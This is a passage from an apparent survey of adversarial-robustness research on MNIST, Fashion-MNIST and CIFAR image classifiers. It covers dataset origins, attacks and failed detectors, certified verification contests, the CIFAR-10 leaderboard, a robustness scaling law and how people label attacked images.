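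*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also allows a comparison of colour with grey. Mahmood and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, using grey and colour versions of the same 40 × 50 scans. Their linear classifier had 2,001 parameters for grey images and 6,001 for colour ones, because the colour version had three weights per pixel, as in the copying example above. If extra channels help the attacker and colour adds little information about the class, the colour models should be no more robust than the grey ones. Testing this takes care, because the usual white-box attacks left three of the six kinds of model with some accuracy even with an unlimited budget. Numerical errors had turned gradients into zeros, so Mahmood and colleagues had to change the attack's loss. The task has only two classes and the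 pictures are mostly paper and ink, so it is closer to MNIST than to CIFAR-10.

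## MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

MNIST's pixels are nearly all blank or full ink because its makers started from black-and-white scans. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had collected handwritten digits as 128 × 128 images whose pixels were either on or off. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box, then placed it in a 28 × 28 frame with its centre of mass in the middle. Shrinking the digits introduced grey values mainly along the edges of strokes, where one new pixel covered both ink and paper.

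NIST's training digits came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees, and its test digits from 500 high-school students, whose writing was harder to classify. To make the training and test sets similar, LeCun and colleagues put digits from 250 students in each, then added employees' digits until each set had 60,000 images. They then cut the test set to 10,000 images, and the other 50,000 were lost. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) notes that no writer appears in both sets.

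Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced every MNIST digit back to its source and rebuilt the missing images. A small network trained on MNIST misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the rebuilt ones. Twenty-five years of reuse seem to have made published scores slightly too good, but classifiers ranked much the same on both sets.

Students wrote the first 5,001 images in the MNIST test set, and only 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the other 4,999, which are much cleaner. Attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on only the first few hundred or thousand images. On MNIST, that probably makes a model look less robust than it would on the whole test set. A random sample of the test set avoids this problem.

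When two models face the same test images, small differences can be meaningful. Let n₁₂ be the number of images that only the first model gets wrong, and n₂₁ the number that only the second gets wrong. By Yadav and Bottou's test, the first model is worse, with 95% confidence, if

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

With counts of 40 and 10, the difference is 30, which exceeds the threshold of 12. The accuracy gap is only 0.3 points, which separate error bars could easily hide. The same test works for robust accuracy if both models are tested with the same attack on the same images.

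### Why Fashion-MNIST copies MNIST's format

By 2017, classifiers had passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST, which left little room for improvement. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as widely considered too easy for current research. Xiao and colleagues thought people kept using MNIST because it is small and every machine-learning library can load it. They therefore gave Fashion-MNIST the same image size, number of classes, division into training and test sets, and file format. Researchers can switch datasets by changing only the download address.

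The Fashion-MNIST pictures are front views of products sold by Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Xiao and colleagues took thumbnails of 51 × 73 pixels, trimmed the background, and shrank the longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns. They sharpened the picture, padded the shorter side, inverted the brightness and converted it to greyscale. They left out white products, which hardly stand out from the pale background. Zalando's fashion experts labelled each product by type, and a separate team checked the labels.

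The ten classes in Fashion-MNIST are T-shirts and tops, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. Several of these look alike at 28 × 28 pixels. The best method in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, a support vector machine, reached 89.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 97.3% on MNIST.

### Why L∞ robustness is easy on MNIST

Most MNIST pixels are near 0 or 1, so an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can push few of them across a rounding threshold of 0.5. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues used two kinds of artificial data to work out how much this helps.

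The first is the Gaussian model. It has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an example is

x = yθ + σg

- θ is a fixed list of d numbers, each of typical size 1.
- g is random noise, with d independent values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- σ sets the strength of the noise, and may be as large as a small constant c times d^(1/4).

All the pixels together then indicate the class well, even though any one of them is a poor clue. Suppose a classifier trains on a single example, stores w = yx as a template, and labels a new image by the sign of the sum of all wᵢxᵢ. The correct class contributes about d to this sum, and the noise about σ²√d, or c²d. If c is small enough, the classifier is right at least 99% of the time after one example.

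An L∞ attacker can lower the sum by ε times the total of all |wᵢ|. After one example, w is mostly noise, so a typical |wᵢ| is about σ and the attacker can remove about εσd. That exceeds d once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n, so the learner needs at least about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer examples. Their attacker makes the best estimate of θ that the training examples allow, subtracts it from images of class +1 and adds it to images of class −1. If no entry of the estimate is larger than ε, the training data no longer help to tell the classes apart, and a classifier can only guess. The factor √d, where d is the input dimension, is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. These values are useful only for comparing the datasets,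 because the theorem multiplies them by unknown constants.

The second kind of data, the Bernoulli model, imitates MNIST. Every entry of θ and x is −1 or +1, and each xᵢ equals yθᵢ with a probability slightly above one half. One example is again enough for good accuracy without an attacker, and a linear classifier again needs many more to be robust. But a thresholding function solves the problem:

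T(x)ᵢ = +1 if xᵢ ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise

Thresholding restores every pixel exactly if ε is below 1, which corresponds to 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. With thresholding, one example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1%. So two datasets can be equally easy without an attacker but differ by a factor of about √d in the number of examples needed for robustness.

In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training gave about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10, the best published CIFAR-10 figure at the time. Attacks on MNIST are also usually allowed much larger perturbations, so the difference in difficulty is greater than the gap between these figures. The CIFAR-10 network classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but its accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on attacked test images, so its robustness did not generalise.

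They also replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). A blank pixel raised by up to ε still produces 0 in both. With these filters, MNIST networks needed far fewer training images to become robust, and even ordinary training nearly matched the best published robustness at a budget of 0.1. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

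The only attack was 20-step PGD, and the filters' gradient is zero wherever a pixel stays below ε, so the results are less reliable for attack budgets larger than the filter's own ε. But the explanation fits Ding and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 images with pixel values pushed towards 0 and 1.

Near-binary pixels are only part of the explanation. Schmidt and colleagues trained models on samples of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and robust accuracy required more images than clean accuracy on all three. On SVHN, which has a large extra training set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy. A lack of data may therefore limit robustness on photographs, although these are far more complicated than the Gaussian model.

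### Detectors that worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers and evaded all of them. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, knew its type, or knew it completely.

One detection method used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies and sorts them from most to least variation. Adversarial MNIST digits put unusual weight on the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image. The pixels there are almost always 0, so the last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation. Attacks had made border pixels slightly positive. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those last components unchanged.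 On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, the method found no difference between normal and attacked images. Carlini and Wagner's paper gives the digits' size as 24 × 24 pixels, but the dataset's makers fitted them into a 20 × 20 box, so the blank margin is wider than the two thought.

Another method, based on density, rejected an image if few training images of the predicted class produced similar activity in the network's last hidden layer. It caught attacks on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. On CIFAR-10 it failed completely, because 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical of their class than the original images did. Carlini and Wagner then broke it on MNIST by adding the density score to the attack's loss. This raised the average L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice.

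Detectors trained on adversarial examples showed a similar gap. Two of them caught about 98% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant wrongly rejecting 40% of normal images. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, the MNIST attacks always succeeded and needed L2 changes only about 10% larger than without a detector.

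MNIST can also make a defence look worse than it does on photographs. One detector ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and rejected images whose outputs varied. It caught 75% of the attacks not designed to evade it on MNIST, and 95% on CIFAR-10. The attack that evaded it needed changes less than twice as large as those attacks did on MNIST, but about five times as large on CIFAR-10.

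Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to test on more than MNIST. They found that defences tested only on MNIST typically produced an inaccurate classifier on CIFAR-10, gave no protection there, or were even weaker than other defences. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test in 2017 but expected that researchers might later need harder datasets such as ImageNet.

### Why MNIST is still unsolved

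In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) disputed the common view, based on high L∞ scores, that MNIST was nearly solved. They would call it solved only if a model had at least 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples looked to people as if they could belong to either of two classes.

They ran many attacks on six models and kept the smallest successful change to each image. They used L∞, L2 and a further measure, L0, which counts the changed pixels. Each cell below gives accuracy at the stated budget, followed by the median size of the smallest successful change:

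| Model | Clean | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 99.1% | 0%; 0.08 | 8%; 1.1 | 19%; 9 |
| Network with rounded input | 98.5% | 64%; 0.34 | 3%; 0.9 | 38%; 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22%; 0.19 | 53%; 1.5 | 34%; 10 |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 98.8% | 88%; 0.34 | 35%; 1.4 | 0%; 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8%; 0.23 | 80%; 2.3 | 78%; 22 |
| ABS with rounded input | 99.0% | 77%; 0.44 | 39%; 1.3 | 82%; 36 |

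Mądry and colleagues' model does best at the L∞ budget it was trained for, but changing four pixels is typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for an undefended network. Thresholds don't help against this attack, because an L0 attacker can change a pixel from blank to full ink. The model also confidently labelled meaningless noise as a particular digit.

The L2 score of Mądry and colleagues' model depends heavily on the attack. Its accuracy was 88% under a repeated gradient attack but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final answers. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5, which the Boundary Attack reduced to 1.4. The model's L∞ ranking also depends on the size of perturbation allowed. It is 11 points ahead of ABS with rounded input at 0.3, but would be well behind at 0.35.

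Schott and colleagues designed ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which trains a separate image generator for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the closest match that each generator can produce, then picks the digit with the best match. Many of the adversarial examples that fool ABS look like something between two digits.

The ABS scores may still be too high, because the model runs an optimisation for each prediction. RobustBench excludes models with this design. Schott and colleagues wrote a special attack for ABS and calculated a lower bound of 0.69 for the average L2 change needed to fool it. That is far below the median of 2.3 they measured with their attacks, so the true value remains uncertain. The design also works poorly on photographs, with a clean accuracy of only 54% for a preliminary CIFAR-10 version.

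### Changes that alter the true label

A high L∞ score can be a sign of a problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that people see a different digit but the model's answer stays the same.

Their automated method takes a digit, such as an 8, and compares it with training images of other digits, which it may rotate or shift slightly. It picks the closest image and makes the 8 as similar to it as the budget allows. For L0, it also groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and tries to change as few clusters as possible. One of the researchers edited further digits by hand within the same budgets.

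Forty people labelled the altered images, which were mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw an image gave it the same new label.

| Images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automated (about 26 pixels changed on average) | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

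Robust accuracy is scored against an image's original label after every permitted change. If people relabel 21% of digits at 0.3, the customary MNIST budget, a model that always agreed with them could score at most 79%. The automated test used 100 images, so the 21% has a standard error of about 4 points, but a better attack could only raise the true share. Scores near 90% at this budget therefore seem to require a model to disagree with people on some images.

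One model had a certified accuracy of 87% at L∞ 0.4. On the 50 handmade digits at that budget, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On the automated ones it agreed 63% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 60%. People had relabelled 88% of the handmade digits and 37% of the automated ones, so a model that kept its original answers would agree with them about as often. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same even when the digit changes.

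Tramèr and colleagues also measured how often other models gave the new label on the digits that people had relabelled. At 0.3, an undefended network did so 33% of the time and Mądry and colleagues' model never did. These rates are based on few images, since most of the attempts at 0.3 had failed. But when they trained a series of models against increasing L∞ budgets, agreement with people also fell as the budget rose. Even models trained at less than 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

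A model can learn to ignore such large changes because MNIST digits are uniform. For example, the number of pixels above 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8. A change of 0.4 hardly affects this count, since blank pixels stay below 0.5 and full-ink pixels stay above it. In handwriting generally, the count would depend much more on the pen. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training images, high robustness at large budgets became harder to reach. The models agreed with people more often than before, but still less often than an undefended network.

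Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models could withstand large changes. For photographs, the usual limits on changes are much smaller, and models trained to those limits are less likely to become too insensitive. They expect the same trade-off to appear with photographs as robustness improves.

### What Fashion-MNIST adds

Fashion-MNIST has many mid-grey values, so models can't rely on MNIST's main shortcut. Fashion-MNIST also leaves more room for improvement. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained model was about 21 points less robust on it than on MNIST, even though the allowed perturbation was a third as large.

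In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST to test nine defences against black-box attacks. They rejected MNIST because most defences might do well on it, making them hard to tell apart. They wanted a second dataset that differed from CIFAR-10, and many of the defences had not been designed for Fashion-MNIST.

Mahmood and colleagues' main attacker has some of the training images and can submit images to the defended model. The attacker labels the training images with the model's answers, trains a substitute network on them, and attacks the substitute. The resulting images often fool the defended model too. They gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training data, and measured how many percentage points more accurate each defence was under attack than an undefended network.

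Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on each dataset. BUZz, which rejects an image if several networks disagree about it, was an exception on both, but it lowered clean accuracy by 17.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.77 on Fashion-MNIST. The other exception on CIFAR-10 was "The Odds are Odd", a statistical test for attacked images, which gained 19.3 points on average across attackers there but only 2.32 on Fashion-MNIST. The other exception on Fashion-MNIST was BaRT, which applies a random series of image transformations.

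BaRT's clean accuracy was about 48% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on Fashion-MNIST when it used every type of transformation. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that its transformations must be chosen separately for each dataset. They used ten groups on CIFAR-10 and eight on Fashion-MNIST, presumably because colour changes make no sense for grey images. ComDefend, which compresses and reconstructs each image, made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but gained 8.84 points on average on Fashion-MNIST.

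Fashion-MNIST can therefore show that a defence depends on one kind of picture, even though it is easier to classify than CIFAR-10. Like MNIST, it cannot test a defence on colour, large images or many classes, and it has a plain background. The longer side of each product fills the frame, so, unlike in MNIST, the border is not always blank, but a pair of trousers still has empty strips on both sides. A detector could exploit those strips much as the PCA method exploited MNIST's border.

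### Debugging

MNIST is small enough for quick experiments and its results are well known, so it is useful for finding errors in attack code. On an undefended network, PGD at L∞ 0.3 should reduce accuracy to about 0%, and FGSM to a few percent. In Schott and colleagues' tests, the median L∞ change needed to fool such a network was only 0.08. If a new attack leaves accuracy at 40% at 0.3, the likely cause is a mistake in the attack, such as applying the budget to normalised pixels.

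A second check is to set the budget to 0.5, which lets the attack turn every image the same grey. No model can then beat a constant answer, which scores roughly 10%, so a higher score means the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist. The same code can run unchanged on Fashion-MNIST, and on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits, if the test includes noise and blur.

### Formal verification

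Small images also help verification tools, which try to prove that no change within a budget alters a network's answer, or to find a change that does. The main contest for these tools is the yearly VNN-COMP. Thirteen tools took part in the latest edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

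α,β-CROWN came first, as a tool that combines two techniques. It calculates limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer, that hold for every permitted change to the image. If the correct class must always have the highest score, the proof is complete. If the limits are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a certain neuron's output is zero or positive, and calculates tighter limits for each. The number of cases can double with every split, so small networks with few inputs are much easier to verify.

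A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The time limits for a benchmark, a set of related problems, may total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with an MNIST classifier and 100 images. That would allow 3.6 minutes per image, and at the same rate the whole MNIST test set would take 25 days. Certified accuracy estimated from 100 images has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

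The contest's 2026 benchmarks went well beyond digits, with *cifar100_2024*, *tinyimagenet_2024* and problems unrelated to images. Success on MNIST therefore no longer shows that a verification tool is among the best, though a failure there is easier to investigate than one on a larger network. In the 2025 contest, teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). This limits how far a team can tune a tool to particular images.

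The 2026 organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier contests had accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range to allow for rounding errors, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Now the altered image must stay exactly within the permitted range. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

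### Models for small hardware

28 × 28 grey images suit classifiers that have to run on devices with little memory or power. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) used MNIST to study classifiers that store patterns of bits in lookup tables instead of learning numerical weights. These models first turn each pixel into bits by comparing it with several thresholds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel value of 0.7 becomes 1110, and a change too small to cross a threshold has no effect.

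Coutinho and colleagues varied the number of thresholds and kept the rest of the model the same. Their attack repeatedly moved single pixels just across a threshold, within an L2 budget of 3:

| Thresholds per pixel | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 75.5% |
| 4 | 90.0% |
| 6 | 95.0% |

The extra thresholds made the model far easier to attack but barely improved its clean accuracy, which stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. The attack used only the first 200 test images, all written by students, so the success rates may be somewhat higher than on the full test set.

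The result also depends on MNIST's blank pixels, which have a value of 0 and make up about 81% of the test pixels. In a further test with an L∞ budget of 0.15, an attacker could not move any blank pixel across a threshold when the model had four evenly spaced thresholds, because the lowest was at 0.2. With six thresholds, the lowest was at 0.143, which was within the budget, so the share of all pixels whose bits could change rose from 10.3% to 100%. On photographs, which have fewer blank areas, the increase would probably be more gradual.

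Another model, BTHOWeN, places its thresholds according to the average and spread of each pixel in the training data. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel reduced its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds, its accuracy under the same noise was 94.33%. Many MNIST pixels are blank in almost every image, so thresholds based on the training data probably lie very close to 0 for these pixels, and slight noise can cross several at once.

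Coutinho and colleagues then tested similar models on detecting intrusions in network traffic. On MNIST, random L∞ noise had lowered their standard model's accuracy by only 0.09 points. On the traffic data, the average drop was 24.48 points. The noise was three times as large, and the average included models with the more fragile thresholds, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the MNIST result was a poor guide to how badly the standard model could do on the data it was meant for.

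## CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 is where most researchers first test a defence on photographs, which have few of the blank pixels that make MNIST digits easy to defend. Both CIFAR sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman built at MIT. They sent tens of thousands of English nouns to image search engines and shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels. They used the search terms as labels, but many were wrong, so Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton used money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to pay students to check the images for a small number of nouns. The students kept photographs that showed one prominent object of the right class and rejected drawings.

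In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which the CIFAR sets were drawn, contained offensive pictures and used racist and misogynistic slurs as labels. The MIT researchers who built it withdrew it that June and asked others to delete their copies, saying the images were too many and too small to inspect by hand. The CIFAR sets are still available, but researchers can no longer properly use the original collection to draw a fresh CIFAR test set or to get extra training images, as several leading models had done.

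### The classes

The CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. "Automobile" includes SUVs, "truck" means only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither. They are a class of their own in CIFAR-100, which shares no class with CIFAR-10. The 100 classes form 20 coarse groups of five:

| Coarse group | Classes |
|---|---|
| People | man, woman, boy, girl, baby |
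| Large carnivores | lion, tiger, leopard, wolf, bear |
| Large omnivores and herbivores | elephant, camel, cattle, kangaroo, chimpanzee |
| Medium-sized mammals | fox, raccoon, skunk, possum, porcupine |
| Small mammals | mouse, hamster, squirrel, rabbit, shrew |
| Aquatic mammals | whale, dolphin, seal, otter, beaver |
| Fish | shark, ray, trout, flatfish, aquarium fish |
| Reptiles | snake, lizard, turtle, crocodile, dinosaur |
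| Insects | bee, butterfly, beetle, cockroach, caterpillar |
| Invertebrates other than insects | spider, snail, worm, lobster, crab |
| Trees | oak, maple, pine, willow, palm |
| Flowers | rose, tulip, poppy, sunflower, orchid |
| Fruit and vegetables | apple, pear, orange, sweet pepper, mushroom |
| Food containers | cup, bowl, plate, bottle, can |
| Household electrical devices | television, telephone, lamp, clock, keyboard |
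| Household furniture | table, chair, couch, wardrobe, bed |
| Large man-made outdoor things | house, castle, skyscraper, bridge, road |
| Large natural outdoor scenes | mountain, forest, sea, plain, cloud |
| Vehicles 1 | bicycle, motorcycle, pickup truck, bus, train |
| Vehicles 2 | tractor, lawn mower, streetcar, tank, rocket |

CIFAR-100's groups follow meaning more than appearance. A maple looks much like an oak at this size, but a clock and a keyboard, which also share a group, look nothing alike. A model that picks the wrong class within the correct group therefore hasn't always confused two things that look similar.

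### Why CIFAR-10 became the standard test

Cost is one reason. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the work in units of one forward pass, the calculation that turns an image into class scores. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units. A step of TRADES with a ten-step PGD attack takes about 27:

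- 20 for the attack, since each of its steps needs the scores and then the gradient for the pixels
- 1 for the scores of the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison
- 6 to compute the loss on both versions and the gradient for the weights

Adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. A university group can manage that on 50,000 small images. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images and 49 times as many values in each, so the same network at full resolution would need roughly 1,250 times as much computation for one pass through the data.

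CIFAR-10 is also hard enough to expose weak defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports results for a network trained only on FGSM images. By the end of training, its accuracy was 94.22% under FGSM and 75.43% on clean images, but between 0% and 1.6% under stronger attacks. Higher accuracy under an attack than on clean images is a sign that the network has learned to defeat that particular attack.

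The same network had scored over 40% under those stronger attacks at its best point during training. PGD training has a milder version of this problem, called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, then falls as training continues. A CIFAR-10 result therefore depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

### The best results since 2018

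Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scores about 44% under AutoAttack at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack appeared in 2020, so researchers scored earlier models retrospectively. The later milestones below are from Croce and colleagues' leaderboard tables. The two numbers in the name of a WideResNet, a common image network, are its depth in layers and its width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
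|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Collected | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Collected | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Collected | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | Synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | Synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

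The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still trained with the TRADES loss from 2019. Most of the 20-point rise since then seems to have come from more images and larger networks.

Bunzel names a different leader, a model by Amini and colleagues with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. In Croce and colleagues' tables, the same model is second, at 73.10%. The figures probably differ because RobustBench publishes two for each model, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. For example, MixedNUTS has 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an attack adapted to it. Bunzel's 75.28% is probably an AutoAttack score.

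Amini and colleagues' method, MeanSparse, modifies a network that others have already trained. When a signal inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average. Small changes to the image then have no effect on that signal, but its gradient is also zero, which could mislead AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues' tables include six MeanSparse models across the three datasets, and each has a lower robust accuracy than the model it appears to modify. These results are a good reason to treat 73.71% as the record, although they don't prove that MeanSparse reduces robustness, because the original models may not have faced equally strong attacks.

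No newer model on the leaderboard seems to have passed it, since Bunzel's July 2026 survey found none later than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) proposes an add-on that makes leading models more robust by comparing an image's internal features with those typical of each class. The add-on interferes with gradients, so the paper had to devise its own attack to test it. Outside researchers should attack such a model before anyone counts it as a record.

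New defences on small networks score far below the record. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results of around 50% for earlier methods on a ResNet-18. A new method that reaches 52% on that network may be a real advance, even though it is 22 points behind the record. A fair comparison uses models of the same size trained on the same images.

### Synthetic training images

For their 59.53% model of 2019, Yair Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 extra images from Tiny Images and labelled them with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. After Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers turned to image generators trained on CIFAR-10. Most of these are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over several steps.

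Croce and colleagues' tables allow a rough comparison, because one network design, WideResNet-70-16, appears with several kinds of training data:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original only (2020) | 57.14% | 30.03% |
| Original and collected (2020) | 65.87% | 36.88% |
| Original and synthetic (2021) | 64.20% | 34.64% |
| Original and better synthetic (2023) | 70.69% | 42.66% |

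The two 2020 rows are from the same study, so the gains of 8.7 and 6.9 points are mostly due to the collected images. Not all of the later gain is due to better generators, because the training methods also changed between 2020 and 2023.

A generator trained only on the original 50,000 images can still help, because adversarially trained networks overfit badly and the generator can produce more plausible variations than they can memorise. It can't add information about frogs or trucks that the original images lack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one model without any original CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 71.7%, more than the previous record.

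### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this approach could go by training WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of different quality, measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of 0 means the statistics match exactly. The worst generator had an FID of 35.54 and the best 1.65.

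They then fitted a formula to the results. With their published constants, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + F)^0.16

- L is the model's loss on attacked test images.
- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of synthetic training images.
- F is the FID of those images.

The N term shrinks as the network grows, and the D term shrinks as the training set grows. The remaining term depends only on image quality, so a larger network or more images of the same kind can't reduce it. Poor images increase this remaining term. They also make the D term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

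A straight line converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The record model makes a good worked example. It has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images with some original CIFAR-10 images mixed in. If all 500 million samples count as different images with an FID of 1.7, the formula gives

L = 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.563 = 0.697

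and an accuracy of about 73.5%. The measured figure was 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives a score about 1 point lower than this PGD attack, so the prediction was slightly too low.

Image quality sets a floor that makes up about four-fifths of the loss. An infinitely large network trained on infinitely many images of this quality would reach about 84%. Perfect synthetic images would raise the limit to 89.8%, the paper's plateau near 90%. By the same formula, reaching 80% with today's generators would require a network and a training set each about 80 times as large, and so more than 6,000 times the computation.

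The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. Training takes roughly 7,822 × N × D operations, and the best results come from increasing N and D at about the same rate. Earlier record models had too many weights for the number of images they used. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that scored 71.59%, using the same amount of computation as the earlier 70.69% model, which had 267 million weights.

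They estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. That is about 700 million times the 1.4 × 10²¹ operations the record model needed. With the formula's published constants and perfect synthetic images, 10³⁰ operations would allow about 3 trillion weights and 45 trillion images, and give an accuracy near 89%. Human accuracy in their study was 90.46%, slightly above the formula's limit, so 10³⁰ is better read as the point where the curve has nearly flattened than as the compute needed to match humans.

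The formula did well on two sets of synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, which supports it within the range they tested. The plateau is less certain because it is extrapolated far beyond any model they trained, and they excluded the worst generator and some runs of small networks on large datasets. A second formula in the same paper has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit to about 87%. All the models were WideResNets trained in much the same way. A better training method could have a different floor, so the plateau is a forecast only for current methods.

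### How people do on the attacked images

If the limit is near 90%, the cause could be either the networks or the test. Under AutoAttack, the record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' research group labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

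On average, the people were right on about 64% of the attacked images and GPT-4 on 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 images right, which gives an overall human accuracy of 90.46%.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like another class, and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model. One horse, for example, looked like a dog. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

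A robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is probably not a sensible goal. If people reach about 90%, the record model is 17 points below human accuracy, though it is 26 points below 100%. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because it could mean that the attack was weak or that the model keeps the original label even when what the picture shows has changed. Tramèr and colleagues found the second problem on MNIST.

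The exact ceiling is much less secure, for several reasons:

- Three colleagues are a small and unusual sample. They knew the dataset and the purpose of the study.
- They were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they must have missed more than a tenth of these images even before the attack. Perhaps a third of their errors therefore have nothing to do with it.
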